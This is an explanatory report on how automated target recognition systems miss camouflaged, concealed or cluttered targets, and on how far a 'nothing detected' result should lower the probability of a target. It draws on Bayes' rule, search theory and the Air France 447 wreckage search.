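# Automated Target Detection under Camouflage and Concealment, and What a Negative Result Shows

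## What an automated detector reports and what a negative result can mean

Automated target detection uses software to find objects of military interest, such as vehicles, weapons or people, in images from aircraft, drones, satellites and ground sensors. Engineers usually call it automatic target recognition (ATR). A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Performance Measures*, defines ATR in the narrow sense as processing sensor data to locate and classify targets without human help. It uses the term aided target recognition (AiTR) for systems that reduce a person's workload but keep that person in the decision, and adds that most ATR systems are of this kind.

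All automated detectors miss some targets. They miss more when camouflage makes a target resemble its surroundings, when foliage, netting or a building conceals it, or when it stands among clutter (background objects and texture that look like it). A negative result means that the system processed imagery of a place and reported no target there. The place may still contain one, and how strongly the result suggests that it is empty depends partly on what happened to the image between the sensor and the operator's screen.

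### Kinds of imagery and levels of recognition

Visible-light cameras record reflected light, so they need illumination and a clear line of sight. In overhead pictures, dark vehicles tend to blend into shadows.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, and brightness in the image corresponds to temperature. They work at night, but some parts of a vehicle can be much hotter than the ground while others match its temperature, which breaks up the vehicle's outline in the image.

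Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves from a moving platform and builds an image from the echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that SAR works in nearly all weather and light, though grainy noise and geometric distortion make its images hard for people to read.

Detecting an object means telling it apart from the background, recognising it means telling its class, such as tank or armoured personnel carrier, and identifying it means naming its exact type. A US Army review by Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, sets out these levels and a rule of thumb that John Johnson derived from human observers some forty years earlier. The observers needed a resolution of one line pair (a dark stripe beside a light one) across the object's smallest dimension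 to detect it, four to recognise it and eight to identify it. An image can therefore show that something is there without being sharp enough to show what it is.

These words are used in different ways. According to Zhou and colleagues, early radar papers often used "detection" for the first stage of processing alone, and later papers often used it for the first two stages together. To interpret a published probability of detection, the reader needs to know which stage or stages it describes.

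### From sensor to screen

A well-documented system from the 1990s shows the whole chain. The US defence research agency DARPA developed Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP; IMINT is image intelligence) to search radar images for military vehicles, and Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe its recognition software. An unmanned aircraft collects the radar data and a ground station forms the image. The software then looks for candidates by comparing the brightness of each small cell of the image with that of the cells around it. It flags a cell when

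(x − μ) / σ > K

where x is the cell's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding clutter, and K is a threshold. The engineers set K at 3.5. A vehicle that does not stand out from its surroundings by that margin drops out here, and no later stage processes it.

The software groups neighbouring flagged cells and cuts a small image, called a chip, around each group. It measures features of the object in the chip, such as length and width, and turns them into a score for how much the object resembles a target. Other modules add scores based on terrain information and comparison with earlier images. The software combines the scores, ranks the candidates and drops those below a second threshold. It compares the remaining candidates with stored templates of ten vehicle types, 72 for each type (one for every five degrees of viewing angle), and labels each candidate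 as the best match or "unknown". This step needs fine resolution. The share of correct labels was 93.9% at 0.3 m and 45.4% at 1.0 m before the engineers added a sharpening step.

Finally, the display marks the candidates on the image, and analysts compare each one with its best-matching templates and write the target report. The design goal was for two analysts and a supervisor to finish within five minutes of receiving the data. The older practice took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes.

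Each stage removed false alarms but also discarded some real targets. In a test of the three main stages, the first kept 1,451 of 1,528 target images (a probability of detection of 0.95) and 905 false objects from 30 square kilometres of background. The second stage cut the false objects to 30 and the probability of detection to 0.9. The third cut the false objects to 3 and the probability of detection to about 0.8, so the three stages together lost roughly 300 of the target images.

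Camouflage made the losses larger in an earlier Lincoln Laboratory system of the same three-stage design. Novak, Owirka and Netishen, in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (1993), ran it on 162 targets under radar camouflage, and the probability of detection fell from 0.82 after the first stage to 0.75 after the second and 0.70 after the third. For 177 uncamouflaged targets, it stayed at 1.00 throughout. The engineers had trained the later stages on those same uncamouflaged targets and set the thresholds to keep them all, so the 1.00 is not a fair basis for comparison.

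Current detectors use neural networks instead of hand-made features, but the order of steps is similar. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in two common designs. The network extracts visual features, proposes rectangular boxes that may contain objects, adjusts the boxes, and gives each a score for every class on its list and for "background". For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, one design proposes 1,000 boxes and the other 163,206. The detector then discards boxes below a minimum score and finally deletes those that largely overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class, since these are usually duplicates.

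An object can be lost at any of these points, and Miller and colleagues distinguish five ways this can happen. There may be no box that covers the object, or the adjustment may shift a good box off it. The network may score the object as background or as a different target class. The last step may also delete the well-placed box and keep a worse one. Only some of these failures leave the screen blank. A tank labelled "truck", or marked with a box slightly out of place, counts as a miss on a benchmark, but an operator would still see a mark.

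Aerial images are often too large for a network to process at full resolution, so operators cut them into overlapping tiles, run the detector on each tile and merge the results. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice routine for small objects in drone and satellite imagery. A target can also be lost during merging.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

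Suppose that a drone images 1,000 squares of ground and that 100 of them hold one vehicle each. The numbers below are invented.

| | System reports a target | System reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| No vehicle | 45 false alarms | 855 correct rejections | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The probability of detection is the share of vehicles that the system reports (80 of 100, or 80%). The negative predictive value is the share of blank squares that really are empty (855 of 875, or 97.7%). The same 20 missed vehicles count in both figures, but they make up one in five of the vehicles and only 2.3% of the blank squares. A commander would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 97.7% that the system finds nearly every vehicle.

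The negative predictive value is high mainly because vehicles are scarce. A system that was switched off would report nothing in all 1,000 squares and would still have a negative predictive value of 90%, with a probability of detection of zero. If vehicles stood in 500 of the squares and the error rates stayed the same, 100 of the 575 blank results would be misses, and the negative predictive value would fall to 82.6%. Bayes' rule, covered in the next section, gives the general relation.

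The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the threshold, the score above which the system shows a possible target. The middle row here repeats the table above.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Probability of detection | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 99.3% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 97.7% |
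| High | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 95.7% |

A higher threshold gives the operator fewer false alarms to dismiss but leaves more vehicles unreported. The chosen threshold can differ even within one system. *Group Evidence Matters* (2025), a method for drone images, uses a base threshold of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.15 on tiles. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the probability of false alarm for every threshold. A probability of detection is of little use without the matching false-alarm figure, because software that declared a target at every pixel would score 100%. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a threshold chosen on test data is not guaranteed to perform the same on new data, and treats every performance figure as valid only for the operating conditions of the test, which include its targets, sensor, environment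 and settings.

Two further problems make it hard to judge a negative result from published figures. The first is the scoring rules. According to the same chapter, testers may not penalize a system for missing targets that are mostly obscured, out of range, half outside the image or under camouflage netting. A probability of detection from such a test leaves out the cases in which a negative result is most doubtful. Civilian benchmarks have similar rules. Becker and colleagues point out that the official scoring for DOTA, a large collection of aerial images, ignores objects smaller than 8 pixels.

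The second difficulty is that few tests count correct rejections. They are easy to count in the invented example because it is divided into squares, but a real landscape has no fixed number of places where a false alarm could occur. Testers therefore report false alarms per square kilometre, per image or per square degree of view. Some infrared studies report the total area of false detections as a share of the image, as *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes. To calculate a negative predictive value from any of these measures, someone must first decide how large a "place" is and how many places hold targets.

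### Reasons for a blank screen

A screen with no marks on it can come about in at least seven ways.

1. There is nothing there, and the blank is a correct rejection.
2. The software never processed a usable image of the place. The flight path may have missed it, or cloud may have covered it (a problem for visible and thermal cameras, much less for radar). Some systems also skip the edges of each image or discard frames of poor quality. Strictly speaking this is no negative result at all, but on a display that shows only alerts it looks like one.
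3. The target covers too few pixels. Ratches and colleagues' laboratory tests showed detection falling as resolution grew coarser, and small objects remain difficult: on a benchmark of drone images, *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) puts the accuracy that its improved detector still loses to missed objects at 10.2 points, against 6.4 points for false alarms on background.
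4. Something hides the target, whether netting, trees or a roof. A later section explains the physics.
5. The target's type is not on the system's list of classes. A neural detector treats everything outside the list as background. Even a listed type can fail in an unfamiliar state: the SAIP classifier, trained on a T-72 tank without fuel drums, returned "unknown" for 39 of 255 images of a T-72 that carried them.
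6. The software found the target as a candidate, but the score fell below the threshold.
7. A later filter removed it. Terrain and change-detection modules can mark down a real vehicle. Many systems also cap the number of candidates they pass on, and in one textbook example a first stage needed a list of 8 candidates per image to include 95% of the targets while another needed 64. Merging can do harm too: in one setting of Becker and colleagues' own merging method, 20 to 25 points of recall disappeared for objects close to another of the same class, and a finer setting recovered most of the loss.

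The reasons overlap, since netting that hides part of a vehicle will often also lower its score. Some are much easier for an operator to rule out than others. A record of which ground the system processed shows whether the second applies, and the class list does the same for the fifth. Running the same image again at a lower threshold can recover a target that narrowly failed, but it also produces more false alarms and cannot reveal a target under cloud. A target that leaves no trace in the image is hard to rule out because the system's output is the same as for an empty field. Only different evidence, from another sensor, another angle or someone on the ground, can distinguish the two.

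### Why reviewing alerts does not reveal misses

In most AiTR systems, a person checks what the software has marked. In the invented example, that person opens 125 squares and, with enough skill, can reject all 45 false alarms. The 20 misses are in the 875 squares that nobody opens, so this kind of review can make the alerts more trustworthy but cannot raise the probability of detection above 80%. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 4 of the 80 hits, the whole system's probability of detection falls to 76%.

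This division of labour made sense for 1990s software. In Ratches and colleagues' comparison on the same low-clutter images, people and machines detected about the same share of targets on average (0.68 and 0.69), but the machines produced about 8.2 false alarms per square degree of view and the people about 0.2. People were far better at avoiding false alarms, the errors that a review of alerts can catch.

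It also means that the reviewer sees every false alarm on the screen and spends time on it, but learns of a miss only later, from some other source, or never. This experience gives the reviewer good grounds for judging compliance, which means acting on an alert, but almost none for judging reliance, which means treating the absence of an alert as a sign that no further search is needed.

Someone has to check areas where the system reported nothing to find its misses. In the example, 50 randomly chosen blank squares would contain about one missed vehicle on average, so finding none would be weak reassurance. The check also works only if a person can see the target on the screen, and the displayed picture may contain less information than the software received. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a system that processes 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel while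 its operator watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits.

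## How far a negative result should lower the probability of a target

When the system reports no target in a square, an operator can calculate how far that result should lower the probability of a target there without inspecting the square. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It needs three numbers: the probability of detection, d; the false alarm rate, f, the share of empty squares where the system reports a target; and the prior probability, p, the probability before the search that the square contained a target.

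Imagine many places like the one under search. A share p of them hold a target, and the system misses it with probability 1 − d, so these places produce a share p(1 − d) of blank results. The other places are empty, and the system correctly stays silent in a share 1 − f of them, which adds (1 − p)(1 − f). The posterior probability is the part of all the blank results that comes from places with a target:

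P(target present | nothing reported) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the prior probability of a target is 50% and the false alarm rate is 5%, a negative result from a detector with a 90% detection probability lowers the probability of a target to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. With a detection probability of 30%, it falls only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%, although the operator sees the same screen. The detection probability of 0.70 that Novak and colleagues measured for vehicles under radar camouflage would leave about 24% on the same assumptions.

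The posterior depends as much on the prior as on the detector. This table gives the posterior after one negative result, with the false alarm rate still at 5%.

| Prior | Detection probability 90% | 60% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 42% |
| 80% | 30% | 63% | 75% |

If a mediocre detector finds nothing where there was an even chance of a vehicle, the probability that one is there can fall to 30%. The probability can also be 30% after a good detector finds nothing, if a vehicle was very likely to begin with.

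The rule is simpler in odds, the probability of a target divided by the probability of none. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − d) / (1 − f), where d is the detection probability and f is the false alarm rate. This factor is about 0.11 for the 90% detector and 0.74 for the 30% one. The false alarm rate hardly affects it as long as the rate is small. With a 50% prior, raising the rate from 5% to 20% moves the 90% detector's posterior only from 9.5% to 11%. If d equals f, the factor is 1 and the negative result carries no information. A very low probability is also hard to reach with a single look, since getting from 50% to 1% requires a detection probability of about 99%.

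Small probabilities add up over a large area. In the earlier invented example, each blank square had a 2.3% chance of holding a missed vehicle. Among 100 such squares, the chance that at least one holds a vehicle is about 90%, if the squares are independent. A valley covered by those squares therefore probably holds a vehicle, even though each square is probably empty.

A negative result also applies only to the time of the search. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to planning searches at sea, explains that a completely effective search removes the need to return to an area only if the object is stationary. A vehicle can drive into a square after the drone has left, so the probability that the square contains a target rises back towards the prior as time passes.

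### A target that stays hidden

So far the detection probability has been a single number, but a vehicle under a net and a vehicle on a road do not have the same chance of detection, and the operator does not know which of them to expect. Suppose that a target, if there is one, is hidden half the time. The system detects it with probability 90% in the open and 20% when hidden. (These rates are invented; measured ones come in the sections on image tests and field trials.)

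The average detection probability is 55%, so one negative pass takes a 50% prior down to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.475), or about 32%.

How to treat a second and third pass depends on whether the target's state changes between them. If the vehicle stays under its net all day, a system that missed it in the morning will probably miss it again. When the state doesn't change, the chance of missing the vehicle three times is 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 0.257. Cubing the average miss rate of 45% gives 0.091 instead. Both calculations below treat false alarms on different passes as independent.

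| Passes with nothing reported | Posterior if the target stays hidden or exposed throughout | Posterior if misses are taken as independent | Odds of hidden to open, if a target is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 64 to 1 |
| 3 | 23% | 10% | 512 to 1 |

Treating three negative passes as independent gives a 10% probability that the vehicle is there, less than half the correct figure. If the vehicle stays put, it takes nine negative passes to lower the probability to 10%. The independent calculation would be right only if the vehicle moved in and out of cover at random between passes.

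The last column shows why later passes lower the probability so little. A pass is eight times as likely to miss a hidden target as an exposed one (0.8 against 0.1), so each negative result multiplies by eight the odds that any target present is hidden rather than exposed. After one pass, nearly all the remaining risk comes from hidden vehicles, which this sensor usually misses.

If concealment is complete, the system reports a target in the hidden vehicle's square only as often as it raises a false alarm in an empty one, 5% of the time, so further passes can't help distinguish the two. Repeated negative results still rule out a vehicle in the open, but the posterior never falls below 33%.

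After a negative result, a different sensor can lower the probability of a target more than a repeat with the first, even if it is less capable on average. Suppose a second sensor has the same false alarm rate and detects 50% of targets, whether or not they are hidden from the first. A negative from one pass with the second sensor alone would leave the probability at 34%, compared with 32% for the first. But if the first sensor has already found nothing, a negative from the second lowers the probability to 20%, while another negative from the first lowers it only to 26%. A new viewing angle can have the same effect if the target is hidden only from one side. The gain depends on the second sensor having different weaknesses, so if a roof hides the target from both, a negative from the second adds little.

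The same reasoning applies to video. A drone that hovers over a wood for ten seconds at 30 frames a second collects 300 images, but the canopy, the sun angle and the software are the same in all of them. If the detector misses a vehicle in one frame because of a branch, it will probably miss it in most of the others. Treating the frames as 300 independent looks would make the posterior probability of a target far too small.

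### Koopman's formula and the terms of search and rescue

Operations researchers faced these problems long before automated detection existed. According to Richardson's *Search Theory*, the field began in the Second World War with B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had developed many of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942.

One of these was sweep width. A real sensor misses some objects close to its path and catches some that are farther away. Its sweep width, W, is the width of the strip that a perfect sensor would need, one that catches everything inside the strip and nothing outside, to find the same number of objects. If a searcher travels a distance L at random through an area A, Koopman's random-search formula gives the probability of detecting an object that is somewhere in the area:

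POD = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

The derivation divides the track into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so its chance of detecting the object is WL/(nA). If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows.

The quantity WL/A is the coverage. An aircraft with a sweep width of 0.5 km that flies 200 km over an area of 100 square kilometres has a coverage of 1 and a detection probability of 63%. The probability is below 100% because a random track crosses some ground twice and misses other ground. Doubling the distance raises the probability to 86%, and tripling it raises it to 95%.

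Under this formula, an aircraft that flies far enough will find any object with a sweep width above zero. But concealment reduces the sweep width, and the planner may not know by how much. In the earlier example, the 90% detection rate in the open corresponds to a coverage of 2.3, and the 20% rate for a hidden target corresponds to 0.22. A hidden vehicle therefore has about a tenth of the sweep width of an exposed one, so the aircraft would have to fly about ten times as far for a 90% chance of finding it.

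Averaging the two sweep widths overstates the probability of detection. The average coverage is about 1.26, for which the formula gives 72%, but the true average over hidden and exposed vehicles is 55%. The extra effort is largely wasted on vehicles in the open, which the system would have found anyway. The planner has to apply the formula to hidden and exposed vehicles separately and then average the results.

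Some targets are detectable only at certain moments. Brintzenhofe's *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals* points out that analysts typically calculate sweep width for a continuous signal, although almost every type of target gives off at least one kind of intermittent signal. A target that is silent as the aircraft passes is effectively hidden from a passive receiver.

Search-and-rescue planners divide the chance of finding someone into two parts: the probability of detection (POD) and the probability of area (POA), which is the chance that the person is in the area under search. A presentation to IKAR, the international mountain rescue commission, states the relation between them:

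POA × POD = POS

POS is the probability of success. The U.S. Coast Guard uses the same equation but calls the probability of area the "probability of containment". A negative result is weak evidence of absence if POD was low, and a high POD does not help if the team searched the wrong place. Searchers in the field can easily lose sight of this distinction. In its training slides, the Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012) notes that searchers see a search as binary, because the team either found the person or did not, whereas POD is mainly a tool for planners.

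Suppose an area has a POA of 60% and a team searches it with a POD of 75% but finds nothing. The U.S. Coast Guard multiplies 60% by the 25% miss rate and records a new value of 15%. This method subtracts the search's 45% chance of success from the original total but doesn't rescale what remains, which makes it convenient for tracking many searches. To get the current probability that the person is in the area, the planner must divide 15% by the remaining 55% (15% inside the area and 40% outside), which gives 27%. An operator who read 15% as the current probability would underestimate the chance that the person is there by almost half.

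The guide also combines the PODs of repeated searches of one area. If two searches have PODs of 60% and 70%, the cumulative POD is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%, assuming the searches are independent. For a person lying under dense trees who does not answer when called, 88% would be too high for the reasons given above.

A rescue planner usually has good reason to believe that the missing person is somewhere, so a failed search of one area raises the probability of all the others. A military operator may be looking for a vehicle that does not exist. The operator can still apply Bayes' rule by treating "nowhere" as one more possible location, whose probability also rises after a failed search. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a search that keeps failing as its cumulative probability of success reaches 60%, 80% and 90% on successive days, and advises planners to ask at high values whether they are looking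 in the wrong place. The military operator lacks this warning sign, because the same run of failures looks like confirmation that there is no target.

### The search for Air France Flight 447

A well-documented case of a misleading negative result is the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had the aircraft's last known position and calculated that the wreckage must lie within 40 nautical miles of it. After two years of failed searches, the BEA planned another using a probability map by the company Metron, and found the wreckage within about a week. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they made the map in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

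They began with a prior that combined three accounts of where the aircraft could have come down. The first spread the probability evenly over the circle (weight 35%). The second used nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of the start of the emergency (35%). The third traced recovered bodies backwards through the winds and currents (30%). The team drew 75,000 possible wreck locations from this prior and weighted them equally. After each failed search, they multiplied each location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This applies Bayes' rule, assuming no false alarms, to every location at once.

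The result depended on the miss probabilities, and the team had to rely on judgment for several of them. Aircraft and ships had searched for almost six days before they found any floating debris. Such a long failure would have been improbable under the Coast Guard's detection tables, so Stone and colleagues assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Under that assumption, the failure could reduce the weight of any location by at most 30%.

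The acoustic search mattered most. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to send out sound pulses under water for about 40 days. Two ships towed receivers along the expected flight path and heard nothing. The team calculated that the receivers had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 m to the side. They used 90% rather than a higher figure because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be too optimistic in earlier searches.

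They also allowed for dead beacons. From earlier crashes, they estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92

However, the beacons might have been so close together that a crash would destroy both or neither. In that case, the chance of detection was 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The team weighted the independent case at 25% and the dependent case at 75%, which gave a detection probability of 0.77. Because no beacon was heard, they multiplied the weight of each location within range by 0.23.

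The beacons are a real example of a hidden state. By the team's figures, there was a 16% chance before the search that both were dead. If the wreck was within range of a search path, hearing no signal raised that chance to about 70% (0.16 / 0.23).

A repeat of the acoustic search would have had the same problem as a repeated pass over a hidden vehicle. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying a location's miss probability by 0.23 when a search path came within range of it. If they did so separately for two neighbouring paths, the factor would fall to 0.05. But a beacon that is dead on one path is also dead on the next, and on the team's own estimates of beacon survival, the chance of two silent passes is about 0.17. The BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) reconstructed the route of the towed receiver and found that it had in fact passed the wreck twice, on 22 and 23 June 2009. It came within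 about 2,350 m and 2,000 m of the beacon that underwater robots later recovered, close enough in theory for an operator to have heard a working beacon both times.

Sonar searches of other areas in August 2009 and in April and May 2010 also failed. The 2010 search began north-west of the last known position, in a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had described as a 95% confidence zone. The Metron team gave the sonar a 90% chance of detecting the wreckage if it lay in the areas searched.

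*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2011) puts the cumulative chance that the searches would have found the wreck at 41% after the acoustic search, 45% after the first sonar search and 58% after the second. So even assuming the beacons had probably worked, the searches had a 42% chance of finding nothing by that point.

The team doubted the beacons, so it drew a second map that assumed both had been dead. That map left out the acoustic search, which could not have detected dead beacons. The cumulative chance of success fell from 58% to 29%. Locations that only the acoustic search had covered kept their full weight instead of 23% of it, so relative to unsearched ground they were more than four times as probable as on the first map. Many of them lay near the centre of the circle. The BEA started its next search there in March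 2011, skipped the areas that sonar had already covered well, and located the wreckage in early April. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of the second map, on ground that the acoustic search had covered thoroughly.

It is less certain that the beacons were dead than the outcome suggests. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash damaged them, because the one that the BEA recovered gave no signal when connected to a full battery. The BEA calls this test inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the accident. The other beacon was never found. According to a presentation published by ISASI, the international society of air safety investigators, some of the damage may have been chemical, which would suggest that the time under water caused it. Nobody could check for a faint pulse afterwards, because the operators of the towed receivers had not kept the raw signal.

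It makes little difference to a search planner whether the beacons were dead or the ships failed to hear them, because either way an area that looked well searched had not been. The statistician A. H. Welsh (2014) writes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as already searched and built that belief into the prior.

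Two separate maps also left the BEA to decide how far to trust each. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) accepts that a single calculation covering both the location and the state of the beacons would have been better. It would have produced one map for planning and also an estimate of the probability that the beacons had failed. An analyst searching for camouflaged vehicles can do the same by keeping "present in the open", "present but hidden" and "absent" as separate possibilities and updating the probability of each after every pass.

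### When to stop looking

A posterior probability does not settle whether to act as if the place were empty. That depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the posterior probability that a target is present, M the cost of wrongly declaring it absent, and c the cost of another look. As a first test, look again if

q × M > c

If M is 100 units and c is 10, the operator should accept "absent" only if q is below 10%. For a convoy commander whose M is 1,000 units, with c still at 10, q should be below 1%.

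In the earlier example, an aircraft has made three negative passes over a target that may be hidden. If the operator wrongly assumes that the misses are independent, the posterior is 9.6% and the operator stops. The correct posterior, from the same images and detector, is 23%, which gives an expected loss of 23 units, so the operator should continue.

The test is only a first step because another look does not remove all the risk. Another look is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of finding what the earlier ones missed. After three negative passes, a fourth with the same sensor would find a target with a probability of only about 4.6% (the 23% chance that one is present, times a detection rate of 20%). That saves 4.6 units on average, less than the 10 units the look uses. A different sensor that detects half of all targets, hidden or not, would find one with a probability of 11.5%,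 which is enough to justify the look. The operator should therefore look again with a different sensor. If none is available, the right choice may be to stop searching and still act as if a target could be there, for example by taking another route.

The Air France search shows how large such costs can be. The BEA puts the cost of the 2010 sonar search, which found nothing in 52 days on site, at €12 million, and that of the successful 15-day search in 2011 at about €4 million. Stone and colleagues claim that not using a Bayesian method in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh is more cautious, because the earlier planners also used assumptions and evidence to choose where to look. He thinks differences in what they believed may have mattered more than the technique.

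### Unknown priors and unknown concealment

One objection is that the formula's inputs are guesses, so its result can look more precise than it is. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of woods that contain a tank, and armies do not publish how often their camouflage nets work.

The objection has mathematical support. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), a paper on searches for stationary targets, distinguishes between a search's true chance of success and the chance a planner calculates from an assumed prior. It shows that a plan optimal for a blend of several priors can have a lower true chance of success than a plan that combines the searches designed for each prior separately. The true chance approaches certainty as search time goes to infinity, but that is little help to an operator with one hour of flying time.

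Welsh also points out that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties the analyst decides to include, and that it is easy to forget what has been treated as certain. In the three-pass example, an analyst who assumed that every vehicle is in the open would get a posterior of about 0.1%. Allowing a 5% chance that a vehicle is completely hidden raises it to about 5%. Leaving out a possibility is therefore a much bigger mistake than assigning it a somewhat inaccurate probability.

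A commander who skips the calculation and reads "nothing detected" as "nothing there" is still guessing a prior and a detection rate, without stating them. Trying a range of values shows whether the decision depends on those guesses. This table repeats the three-pass example under different assumptions about concealment, keeping the prior at 50%, the detection rate in the open at 90% and the false alarm rate at 5%.

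| Chance that a target, if present, is hidden | Detection rate when hidden: 40% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% | 32% | 44% |

The posterior ranges from 5% to 44%, so any single figure would be misleading, but the decision varies less than the probability. An operator whose limit is 10% can declare the target absent only in the most favourable corner of the table, while one whose limit is 50% can do so for every entry. The operator needs to know more about the concealment only if the limit is between those two values.

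When the prior is the main unknown, the operator can work backwards from the posterior to the prior. After a single negative pass with an average detection rate of 55%, the posterior is below 5% only if the prior was below 10%. A commander may not know whether the prior was 20% or 60% but be quite sure it was above 10%, which is enough to reject the claim that the place is clear.

Detection rates can sometimes be checked during the search itself. Stone and colleagues trusted the sonar partly because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. Phoenix International, which operated the towed receivers, had on-site tests suggesting that they worked, but these tests could not show whether the beacons did. Such a check has to cover the condition of the target as well as the sensor. For example, tests in which an image detector finds every vehicle on open ground do not show whether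 it can find vehicles under nets.

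## Why camouflage, concealment and clutter cause misses

Camouflage and concealment mostly cause misses by lowering a target's score. Clutter mostly causes misses because other parts of the image score highly, so the software or its operator has to raise the score required to report a target.

The brightness test in the SAIP radar system, which requires a cell to be more than 3.5 standard deviations above the surrounding mean, shows how camouflage and clutter can each cause a miss. Suppose the ground around a vehicle has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 (invented numbers). The threshold is then 117.5, and a vehicle at 130 passes. Camouflage that lowers the vehicle's brightness to 112 makes it fail. A vehicle still at 130 also fails if it stands among rocks that raise the standard deviation to 10, because the threshold rises to 135.

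### What lowers a target's score

A target loses contrast when its brightness, colour or temperature comes close to that of the ground. The first layers of a neural detector apply small filters that respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. A faint difference gives a weak response, so the later layers have little information to use. Amplifying the image does not make the target stand out more from the sensor's noise, because it amplifies both. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) shows thermal images of a tank whose engine and road wheels are hot from driving, then of the same tank after it has cooled. Turning up the gain makes the cold tank visible, but in the last image the amplified noise hides it.

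Ratches and colleagues measured how detection depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which they defined as the difference in signal between target and local background divided by the sensor's noise. They ran eight ATR systems on images of a 1:400 scale model of terrain. For every system, detection rose with the ratio and then levelled off at a ratio of about 5. For the systems with the fewest false alarms, detection fell steeply below a ratio of 4 or 5. A modest loss of contrast can therefore greatly reduce detection when the ratio is close to 5, but has almost no effect when the ratio is far higher. Ratches and colleagues had no theory to explain why detection levelled off at the same ratio for such different algorithms.

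A vehicle can also lose its outline while still contrasting with the background. Paint, shadows, netting or branches may divide it into patches that no longer look like one object. Software of the early 1980s traced edges around each candidate, joined them into a closed line and measured the shape inside. If the line closed in the wrong place, the software measured only part of the vehicle or included background such as a bush. Neural networks also learn textures and parts, so they can still detect some vehicles with broken outlines, but fewer of the learned features appear together and the score falls. Finer resolution does not necessarily help. In Ratches and colleagues' high-clutter images, detection fell at the finest resolution as well as the coarsest, because the software had more trouble finding the boundary between the target and background objects.

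Partly covering a target removes some of its features from the image. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 3% of visible pedestrians in street images, 10% of partly covered ones and 27% of largely covered ones. These pedestrians were photographed from a car. Detectors should also miss more vehicles in drone images when the vehicles are covered, but not necessarily at these rates.

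An operator may not be able to rely on a low score to reveal a partly hidden object. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on scenes in which other objects hid a can from a robot's camera. Two models' scores fell somewhat as more of the can was hidden (correlations with visibility of 0.45 and 0.25), while the third model's score did not change with visibility. When the can was heavily covered, almost none of the confident detections from any model landed on it. A confident detection in a crowded scene may therefore belong to a neighbouring object, and the detector can still miss the target beside it.

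Small targets provide little information even in the open. A six-metre truck is 12 pixels long if each pixel spans half a metre of ground, and 3 pixels long if each spans two metres. Many neural networks also shrink the image as they process it, until one cell of the coarsest layer represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The signal from a small vehicle then mixes with the signal from the ground around it, which lowers the vehicle's detection score.

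Detection performance does not fall in a simple way as image quality gets worse. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on simulated satellite images with varying pixel size, blur and noise. Small to moderate degradation caused no sudden collapse in performance. The detectors failed most consistently when severe blur and severe noise were combined. In several experiments they did better on somewhat worse images, but the study did not statistically analyze how much the results vary, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

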